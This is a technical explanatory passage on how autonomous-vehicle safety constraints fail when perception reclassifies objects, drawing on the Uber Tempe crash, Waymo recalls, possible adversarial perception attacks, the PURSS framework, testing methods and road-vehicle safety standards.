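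Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, with 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for her to walk past. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product. The NTSB gives 43 mph as the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian function worked, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the simulated brakes came on. Even so, the result supports the case for a second system that does not take its object list from the first.

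### What Uber changed afterwards

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with different software. It kept an object's tracking history when the object's class changed, and it treated crossing in the middle of a block as a possible goal for a pedestrian. Uber also phased out the suppression of braking and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. The car now braked as hard as the system allowed, even when braking could only reduce the impact. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, because Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on when each system takes priority.

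The company went back to putting two people in each car and added a camera that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. The company also limited the tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a speed of 25 mph.

Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. It reported that this version classified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before the impact. That would have left plenty of room, since the car needed 42 metres even under the old limits. But Uber ran the simulation itself, and according to the NTSB the software contained other changes too, so the result doesn't show how much the retained history contributed. If the new version classified her correctly from 88 metres onwards, it may hardly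 have needed the history.

The reduction in speed is easier to assess. At 25 mph (11.2 m/s), the stopping distance is about 16 metres with the old brake limits and about 11 with the new ones. A car at that speed travels almost 17 metres in the 1.5 seconds of warning that the old software gave. A car that misjudged a crossing pedestrian as the one in Tempe did could therefore have stopped in time if it braked as soon as it detected an object partly in its path. Uber also reported that removing the suppression had not led to more false alarms, but this finding covered only speeds up to 25 mph.

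### A stopped car loses sight of a police officer

More recently, on 19 November 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo filed two recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. One concerned closed motorway lanes, and the other, number 26E087, concerned junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that each recall appears to cover all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles.

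*Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an article on the car-news site AutoSpies, summarises the filing. On 8 May 2026 an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, confirms that the car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view.

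A crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), probably describes the same collision, although it gives only the month of the crash. In Austin, Texas, the Waymo car stopped at a junction where officers were directing traffic, waited for cross traffic to clear and drove on. An officer had directed another car into the junction. The Waymo car slowed to let it pass, but the front left of the other car struck the Waymo car's front right side. The report gives the speed as 8 mph and lists no injuries, though both cars had to be towed. If this is the same crash, the first account left out the most important detail, which is that the Waymo car had lost sight of an officer.

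In the Waymo case, the software stopped detecting the officer and apparently dropped the constraint to stay put, although the officer's order was still in force. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it reclassified the officer, for instance as an ordinary pedestrian. In Tempe, by contrast, the software still detected the object but discarded what it had learned about the object's motion.

A stopping envelope would not have helped much here. At 8 mph (3.6 m/s), with a response time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs less than 3 metres to stop. It can keep that distance clear and still be in the way of a driver whom an officer has waved through. A CBF based on distances to visible objects has the same limitation, because an order to wait has no position or size. The filter would need a separate condition that holds the speed at zero until an officer signals the car to go.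 When the officer is out of sight, the software cannot determine whether the order still applies, and driving on is riskier than waiting.

The RSS principle about limited visibility applies more directly, because the other vehicle came from behind an obstruction. But the principle allows the car to assume that hidden road users follow the normal rules, and at this junction the officers had replaced those rules.

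Waymo began updating its cars in mid-September, according to AutoSpies, and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times, so the fleet had the new software before the recall became public. Neither article describes what the update changes, so it is unclear whether the cars now remember an officer's order or just wait longer.

An earlier Waymo recall looks similar but probably had a different cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, so the evidence for the constraint was still present. The filing mentions features meant to keep Waymo's cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, which suggests that one rule may have overridden another. It is also unclear whether the remedy worked. In November 2026 NHTSA opened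 an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. A car can therefore release a constraint too early even when its perception is correct, and a developer who tests only whether the car stops will miss this failure.

### When someone causes the change on purpose

Nobody interfered with the cars in Tempe or Austin. An attacker could try to produce the same failures by changing an object's appearance so that the classifier assigns the wrong class, disturbing the tracking so that the software gets a wrong speed or path, or suppressing an object's lidar returns so that the object is missing from the point cloud. The examples below show how each attack would affect a safety constraint if it succeeded. Their figures come from arithmetic, not from experiments with attacks.

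A changed appearance matters only if the wrong class lasts long enough. In the earlier example, the car that mistook a pedestrian for a fixed object could still stop if the correct class returned at 30 metres, but not at 20. Whether the car can stop depends on the distance at which the correct constraint returns, which is hard to predict from the share of images the classifier gets wrong.

Suppose a disguise makes the classifier miss a pedestrian in 90 per cent of images, and that the errors are independent from one image to the next. If the filter applies the pedestrian constraint whenever the classifier detects a pedestrian in at least one of the last ten images, the disguise works only if the classifier misses the pedestrian in all ten, a probability of 35 per cent. If the filter follows the majority of the ten classifications, the disguise works more than 99 per cent of the time. Errors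 in successive images are rarely independent, since the object and the light hardly change, so 35 per cent is probably too low. A success rate measured on single images cannot replace a test of the whole vehicle, because the same disguise can be unreliable against one car and almost certain to work against another with an identical classifier.

Interference with tracking can cause harm even when the object is classified correctly. In the RSS example, both cars drive at 20 m/s and the follower needs a gap of 22.0 metres. If the follower's software wrongly estimates the leader's speed at 25 m/s, it calculates the leader's braking distance as 39 metres instead of 25, and the calculated gap falls to 7.9 metres. The filter would then let the follower close to about a third of the distance it needs without recording a violation.

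If the lidar returns from an object disappear and no other sensor detects it, the filter cannot calculate the distance to it, as with any object that perception misses. A camera or radar may still detect the object, but that helps only if the software gives the detection enough weight. In Tempe, the radar had already measured the woman's speed, but the software discarded that measurement when the lidar separately detected an object.

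An attacker could also add a constraint, for instance by making the perception system classify a moving car as a fixed obstruction, so that the vehicle behind it brakes hard on an open road. A filter that always applies the stricter class protects better against disguised hazards, but an attacker can more easily make it brake unnecessarily.

Deliberate interference also undermines some of the guarantees described earlier more than ordinary errors do. The probabilistic envelope of Bernhard and colleagues and the adaptive error bound of Yun and Azizan both assume that future errors will resemble past ones. An attacker looks for inputs that break this assumption, so a risk of 1 per cent in normal traffic does not indicate the risk to a car that an attacker has targeted. The guarantee of the measurement-robust CBF holds under attack only while the error in position or speed stays within its bound,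 and it does not protect against a changed class or a vanished object.

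## How can the constraints be made to hold when the class changes?

The simplest protection against a wrong class is a constraint that does not use the class. The filter requires the car to be able to stop before reaching anything solid in its path. A class can enlarge the margin around an object but never remove the object from the calculation. Safety laser scanners in factories follow this rule, as does Wilkinson and colleagues' filter for a robot arm, which treats every occupied part of its map as an obstacle.

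On a road, the filter has to account for the motion of other objects, because otherwise the car would need 47.0 metres behind every leader. It can use their measured speed rather than infer speed from the class. When perception relabelled the moving car ahead as a fixed obstruction, the required gap jumped because the filter set that car's speed to zero. Radar would still measure 20 m/s, and a filter that used this measurement would require 22.0 metres under either label. The filter would also need a limit on how hard the object ahead can brake. Without a class, it has to assume the limit for whatever can slow down fastest, and raising that limit from 8 to 10 m/s² lengthens the gap by 5 metres.

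The rule causes some false alarms, since spray, exhaust fumes and drifting plastic bags can all reflect a laser beam. It also does little to protect people beside the road. In the pedestrian example, someone stands 2 metres to the side of the strip and 25 metres ahead of a car doing 15 m/s. A class-free envelope imposes no limit until the person enters the strip, one second after setting off. The car then has 10 metres left, covers 7.5 of them before the brakes take effect, and hits the person at 14 m/s. If the car had responded when the person set off, it would have hit them at 3.9 m/s.

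### Keeping the tracking history

Storing past positions with the object instead of with its class helps when a person is already walking. When the class changes, the tracker switches to a new motion model but starts it with the speed and direction it has already estimated. Uber made this change after the Tempe crash. The change takes almost no computing time, and by the earlier arithmetic it reduces the possible speed error just after a reclassification from 4 m/s to 0.4 m/s.

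Keeping a track's history after a class change can mislead the tracker if that history belongs to a different object. Suppose a person steps out from behind a post and the tracker adds their positions to the post's track. If the person has been walking at 2 m/s for 0.3 seconds, the track has moved 0.6 metres, so the tracker's average over the last second is 0.6 m/s. The last 0.3 seconds alone give 2 m/s, with an error of up to 1.3 m/s. A conservative tracker would therefore calculate both estimates after a class change and give the filter the highest speed consistent with the recent measurements until the two estimates agree.

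This remedy does not help with a person who has not yet moved, because their history looks exactly like a post's.

### Accepting a stricter class quickly

The filter can apply a stricter class almost at once, but keep the old constraint after a change to a less strict class until many images agree or the car has passed the object. This avoids the confirmation delay that made the impact so much harder in the pedestrian example, and it protects a pedestrian whom the software briefly relabels as a post. The voting rule of Zhang and colleagues delays both kinds of change equally. A designer could keep the vote for changes to a less strict class and let a "person" label raise the margin immediately.

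Reacting to a single image causes more false alarms. Suppose the classifier mistakes a post for a pedestrian in 1 per cent of images, independently each time, and the car records 50 images of each post as it passes. A filter that reacts to a single image would apply the pedestrian constraint to about 40 per cent of posts. If it waits for two successive images to agree, the share drops to about 0.5 per cent. Real errors tend to persist from one image to the next, so the second image helps less than this. At ten images a second, waiting for the second image adds 0.1 seconds, which raises the impact speed in the example to 5.7 m/s. The car can also brake gently while it waits. With 2 m/s² of braking during a 0.3-second confirmation, the impact speed is 7.1 m/s instead of 8.3.

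No fixed ranking of classes by strictness works everywhere. At the roadside, "pedestrian" is stricter than "post", but in the lane ahead, "fixed obstruction" is stricter than "moving car". The filter therefore has to calculate the safety margin under each class that might be right and use the smallest margin.

### Satisfying every credible class at once

Let Q be the set of classes that perception cannot yet rule out for an object. The combined margin is

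h_Q(x) = the smallest h_k(x) among all classes k in Q

and the combined safe set is the intersection of the sets C_k. While the true class is in Q, a change in which class perception considers most likely has no effect on the constraint.

*PURSS* (Perceptual Uncertainty Aware Responsibility Sensitive Safety), a 2020 paper by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, extended RSS along these lines. An ordinary perception system gives the filter a single world model, or description of the surroundings, such as "pedestrian, standing". PURSS replaces it with an imprecise world model that covers many precise ones, by turning each number into an interval and each class into a broader class. The designer sets a confidence β, the probability that the true situation is among those covered, and the car may take an action only if it is safe in all of them.

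The researchers illustrate this with a leading car at 30 m/s, whose measured speed has a standard deviation of 1 m/s. The speed interval is 29 to 31 m/s at 68 per cent confidence and 28 to 32 m/s at 95 per cent. If the follower also drives at 30 m/s, the RSS values used so far give a gap of 39.1 metres if the measured speed is treated as exact, 42.8 metres at 68 per cent confidence and 46.3 metres at 95 per cent. If the errors were normally distributed even at the extremes, a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong would correspond to about six standard deviations and a gap of 59.3 metres.

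Czarnecki applies the method to classes by having perception first decide whether anything obstructs the lane ahead, and then whether the obstruction is static or a vehicle. The car needs the first decision to avoid a collision, so that decision may be wrong at most once in a billion times, must give the distance to within 5 centimetres, and must always be available. The second decision lets the car follow a vehicle instead of stopping. It may be wrong once in ten thousand times and need only be available 90 per cent of the time. If the software cannot tell a static obstruction from a vehicle, the car acts on the broader class, "obstruction".

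### What the stated confidence is worth

The guarantee holds with probability β only if the perception system estimates its own uncertainty correctly. Salay and colleagues note that trained components can report their uncertainty "as long as they are calibrated", meaning that of all the cases they rate as 95 per cent certain, 95 per cent are in fact right. Calibration on test images covers only part of the problem. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, list seven sources of uncertainty:

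- the definition of the class
- the range of situations in the training and test data
- the scene itself, for instance distance or partial occlusion
- the sensors
- mistakes and disagreements among the people who label the data
- what the model has learned
- differences between the test data and the road

A network's confidence score mostly reflects what the network has learned. It cannot show that the people who labelled the images disagreed about whether someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian.

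Testing alone also cannot demonstrate the smallest error rates. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an error occurs less than once in ten thousand encounters, a developer needs about 30,000 independent encounters without one. For one in a billion, the developer needs about three billion. Weast calls the comparable proof by test mileage infeasible. Czarnecki concluded that machine learning could not yet be assured to the level that collision avoidance requires, and suggested using it to reduce risk further ahead. Perception has improved greatly since then, but the number of encounters needed for the proof hasn't changed. Using multiple sensors can reduce that number if their errors are independent.

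### When one command can satisfy every class

Even if Q always contains the true class, the intersection of the safe sets may not be forward invariant. If each h_k is a valid CBF, each class on its own permits at least one command at every state in its set. The intersection needs a single command u that meets all the conditions:

L_f h_k(x) + L_g h_k(x)·u ≥ −α(h_k(x)) for every class k in Q

One command can satisfy the constraints for every class if the same fallback works for all of them. When a car brakes for an object ahead, keeping its acceleration at or below the lowest limit satisfies every class's constraint, as it does with several cars under RSS. Full braking can meet that limit as long as every h_k is zero or positive.

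The classes can also require opposite commands. Suppose a car is too close to an object to stop and can only swerve. If the object is a cyclist about to turn left, the car has to go right, but if it is a dog about to run right, the car has to go left. The state belongs to both safe sets because a safe swerve exists for each class, but no single command keeps the car in both. The designer therefore has to use a smaller set of states, from which one manoeuvre is safe under every class. For most road situations, this means the car must be able to brake in time without relying on a swerve.

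The set Q must not grow. If perception rules out a class, the intersection gets larger or stays the same, so the car is still inside it. If a class returns, the intersection can shrink and leave the car outside, as in an ordinary reclassification. Czarnecki's 90 per cent figure shows how the car could end up outside. A car following a known vehicle at 22.0 metres would need 47.0 metres whenever the software could only report "obstruction". To avoid this, the filter should start with every plausible class and rule one out only on evidence that is likely to last, because the car will use the extra room.

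Classes can still become a problem again when fog or an unfamiliar object makes perception less certain. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025) treats this loss of certainty as itself a hazard. Its filter uses a learned model to predict what will happen next, and steers the robot away from states where the model's uncertainty would exceed a threshold. The threshold comes from conformal prediction, which uses recorded data to set a limit that a chosen share of similar cases will stay within. If a network is confidently wrong about a class, its uncertainty would stay below any such threshold.

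### What it costs at the roadside

For the roadside object, the relevant classes are "fixed" and "pedestrian", and the pedestrian could be in the car's path after one second. A car that cannot rule out the pedestrian must never be at a distance where it can neither stop nor get past. The earlier condition for the dangerous band, solved for speed, gives the limit

v ≤ 2·a·(t − ρ)

Here t is again the time the pedestrian takes to reach the path. With the example's 0.5-second response and 6 m/s² of braking, the limit is the 6 m/s (22 km/h) found earlier. If the software takes another 0.3 seconds to confirm that the object has started to move, the limit falls to 2·6·0.2 = 2.4 m/s (9 km/h), about the speed of a jogger.

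A car travelling at 15 m/s loses 3.3 seconds if it slows to 6 m/s for one such object, braking and accelerating at a comfortable 2 m/s². The delay is longer when the objects form a row, as parked cars do. A 300-metre street takes 20 seconds at 15 m/s, 50 seconds at 6 m/s and just over two minutes at 2.4 m/s. Koopman and colleagues found the same problem with unknown friction.

More room to the side recovers most of the speed because the pedestrian has farther to walk. The table uses a walking speed of 2 m/s.

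| Distance from the car's path | Speed limit with 0.5 s response | Speed limit with 0.8 s response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0 | 0 |
| 2 m | 6 m/s (22 km/h) | 2.4 m/s (9 km/h) |
| 3 m | 12 m/s (43 km/h) | 8.4 m/s (30 km/h) |
| 4 m | 18 m/s (65 km/h) | 14.4 m/s (52 km/h) |

Each extra metre of clearance raises the permitted speed by 6 m/s, and each extra tenth of a second of response time lowers it by 1.2 m/s. A planner therefore gains far more by moving over a metre early, while the other lane is free, than by classifying slightly faster. A narrow street with oncoming traffic leaves no room to do this. The zero in the first row means that, under this constraint, a car cannot pass close to a possible pedestrian at any speed. Allowing it to pass would require a further assumption, such as that people do not walk into a slow car they can see.

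Using class probabilities can also recover speed, but it replaces the guarantee with an accepted risk. Under a risk threshold like that of Bernhard and colleagues, the car may ignore a class that is unlikely enough. With a threshold of 1 per cent, it could pass an object at full speed if perception gave a 0.1 per cent probability that the object was a pedestrian. If one in a thousand such pedestrians steps out at the worst moment, the risk of a collision is one in a million per object. A car that passes a hundred of these objects an hour would then have such a collision about once in 10,000 hours. A threshold therefore needs to limit the risk per hour of driving as well as per object.

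Context helps to set the probabilities. A detailed map may show that a post has been in the same spot for years, and a fence can prevent anyone from stepping out. A bus stop or a school makes it more likely that someone will. Physical barriers justify a higher speed better than rules or customs do. In Tempe, the lack of a crosswalk made a pedestrian less likely but did not stop one from crossing.

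### Two systems from 2026 and a wrong label

Zhang and colleagues adjust the distances in their CBF for semantic risk, meaning how dangerous or vulnerable a kind of object is. They tested this on 486 simulated paths through six indoor scenes, sorting objects into three risk groups by size. The table compares a version with no extra margins to one with a different margin for each group. Progress is the share of the distance to the goal that the robot covered. The collision rate counts only the part of each path that both versions completed, so that a robot doesn't score better by stopping early.

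| Risk group | Extra margin | Collisions, without and with margins | Progress, without and with margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15 cm | 14.6% and 11.6% | 66.9% and 53.4% |
| Medium | 5 cm | 24.8% and 22.4% | 77.7% and 63.1% |
| Low | None | 26.1% and 26.1% | 64.7% and 64.7% |

The extra margins prevented a fifth of the collisions with high-risk objects, but the robot covered a fifth less of the distance to its goal. Many collisions still occurred in every group, so the filter's formal guarantee did not hold on the maps it used.

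In a hardware test, people steered a small robot towards a basketball and a dog, 12 times each. On average, the filter first intervened 0.36 metres from the ball and 0.56 metres from the dog, and the robot's closest approach was 0.14 metres to the ball and 0.41 metres to the dog. If the software labelled the dog as a ball, the robot could be expected to pass it at about a third of the intended distance. If the software gave the dog a label outside the list of relevant obstacles, the map could omit the dog. Zhang and colleagues assume that suitable margins are given and leave uncertain perception to future work. A safer design would treat every occupied part of the map as an obstacle and use the largest margin for any label that the software cannot rule out.

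Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, leave the perception system unchanged and correct its output while the car is driving. They start with a "perception contract", which specifies the outputs the system might produce for each true state. Inverting the contract gives all the true states that could have produced the current output. They learn this inverted contract from data with a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, so repeated runs give a range of possible states. In each cycle, the software passes the riskiest of these to the controller in place of the measurement.

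They tested the method in CARLA with a car that had to stay in its lane while following another car, in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With two widely used networks for finding cars and lanes, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather cases. The correction made the car safe in 33 of the other 45 and made the drives only 2.8 per cent longer on average. In the remaining 12, the true state was at times outside the spread. On data held back from training, the spread contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time, which is far from the levels that Czarnecki requires.

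The proof also requires an ordering of the states by risk, such that any command that keeps a riskier state safe also keeps the less risky ones safe. Distance to a leading car has this property, since braking for the nearest possible position is also safe for the others. Position in the lane may not, because if the car could be near the left edge or the right edge, the steering command that keeps it on the road in one case takes it off the road in the other. The same problem arises when two classes require opposite commands.

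This correction cannot fix a wrong class. It adjusts the distance to the leading car and the following car's angle and position in its lane, but in every state it considers, the object ahead is a car, not a pedestrian or a fixed obstruction. To cover reclassification, the contract would have to state which classes the software might report for each real object, and developers would need test data on those misclassifications.

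### Testing the claim

A developer who claims that a constraint still holds after reclassification can test this by changing labels in a simulation or on recorded data. The distance at which the label changes matters most. For a car at 15 m/s and the roadside pedestrian, the dangerous band runs from 15 to 26.25 metres. A tester who changes the class at a random point in the last 100 metres would land in this band in about one run in nine. It is better to calculate the band for each speed and change the class at several distances inside it, with the pedestrian setting off at the same moment.

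The test should also include sequences of labels, such as a change from "pedestrian" to "post" at 40 metres and back again at 25. A filter with slow release would keep the pedestrian constraint throughout. Switching repeatedly between "vehicle" and "unknown" would show whether the tracker keeps its history. Teaching material from the University of Edinburgh (2026) refers to a method by Innes and Ramamoorthy for finding rare failures of this kind. The method samples from a model of perception errors and adapts the sampling so that more simulations involve errors that lead to a safety violation.

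The developer has to count such errors per encounter, because accuracy per image doesn't show how often they occur. Two classifiers might each process 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, with 50 images per encounter, and get 2 per cent of the images wrong. One makes a single mistake in every encounter, which slow release can compensate for. The other is wrong in all 50 images of 20 encounters and right in the rest, which leaves 20 people without a pedestrian constraint.

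Mobileye counts only perception errors that inevitably lead to a crash, and measures the average time between them. This excludes harmless errors at long range, but it makes the count depend partly on luck. If the car mistakes a pedestrian for a post inside the dangerous band and the pedestrian stays on the pavement, there is no crash, so the error isn't counted. A developer would learn more by counting every encounter in which the car left the safe set for the object's true class, whether or not anyone stepped out.

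The count should also distinguish between kinds of confusion. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* groups objects by the behaviour that the law requires towards them. Under German traffic law, this gives 39 categories, each with its own set of duties. Objects that require the same behaviour can share a category, so mistaking a tree for a pole may not matter, while mistaking a person for a pole may be critical. The direction can also matter, since mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than the reverse. The usual accuracy scores ignore these differences, and the paper found only limited agreement between its categories and those in common training datasets.

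### Linking perception errors to crashes

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. For learned perception, such arguments often don't connect the performance of the perception component to the safety of the vehicle. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) cites a template whose sample claims include at most 89 crashes per million miles for the vehicle and 87 per cent correct identification of traffic lights for the detector, but the template doesn't show how the two figures are related.

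Their own template, ISCaP (Integration Safety Case for Perception), fills the gap with hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving scenario with a sequence of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. In their example, the software in a car waiting to turn left misses an oncoming vehicle for long enough that the car sets off. A pattern can specify that the software misses objects within 20 metres in at least 30 per cent of images. The argument then sets an upper limit on the crash rate for each pattern, based on limits on how often the scenario occurs, how often the errors occur, and how often the two together end in a crash.

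For the roadside pedestrian, the scenario would be a person within 3.5 metres of the path of a car at 15 m/s, and the error would be a "fixed" label that lasts into the dangerous band. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car meets 20 such people an hour, mislabels one in 10,000 of them, and one in 1,000 of those steps out at the wrong moment. These rates give two crashes per million hours.

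The steps between these claims are deductive, so all the uncertainty lies in the measured rates and in whether the list of patterns is complete. A developer who retrains the classifier has to measure the error rate again but can keep the analysis of the scenario. If the planner is retrained, that analysis may no longer hold, because a new planner may approach parked cars faster or more closely, and the same sequence of errors could then become hazardous. The stopping envelope limits how much the planner can change speed and distance, which makes the argument easier to maintain.

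### What the road-vehicle standards ask for

For a set of common scenarios, IEEE 2846, published in 2022, specifies which kinds of assumption a safety model has to include about other road users, such as how hard they may brake or accelerate, but it leaves the values open. Suitable values for a pedestrian differ from those for a van, so a developer still has to decide which to use while the class is in doubt. One defensible option is to use the values for every credible class.

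ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a component failure, including errors by a classifier that works as designed. According to Hoss and colleagues, its predecessor, ISO/PAS 21448, requires developers to identify events that can trigger hazardous behaviour, such as bad weather or poor reflections, and to assess their effect. A person pushing a bicycle is such an event if the classifier's label switches back and forth as a result. The predecessor was meant for driver assistance and was, by its own account, probably insufficient for higher levels of automation. The full standard, published in 2022, includes those levels.

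UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole vehicle. In the draft that Hoss and colleagues reviewed, a manufacturer had to support its claims about perception with at least the rates of missed objects and false detections, and could add other relevant measures. Errors per encounter and results from injected class changes would be useful additions, because the rate of missed objects gives little information about a pedestrian whom the software detects and then mislabels for two seconds. Hoss and colleagues found that neither document prescribes how to test perception, so the manufacturer chooses the distances and label sequences.
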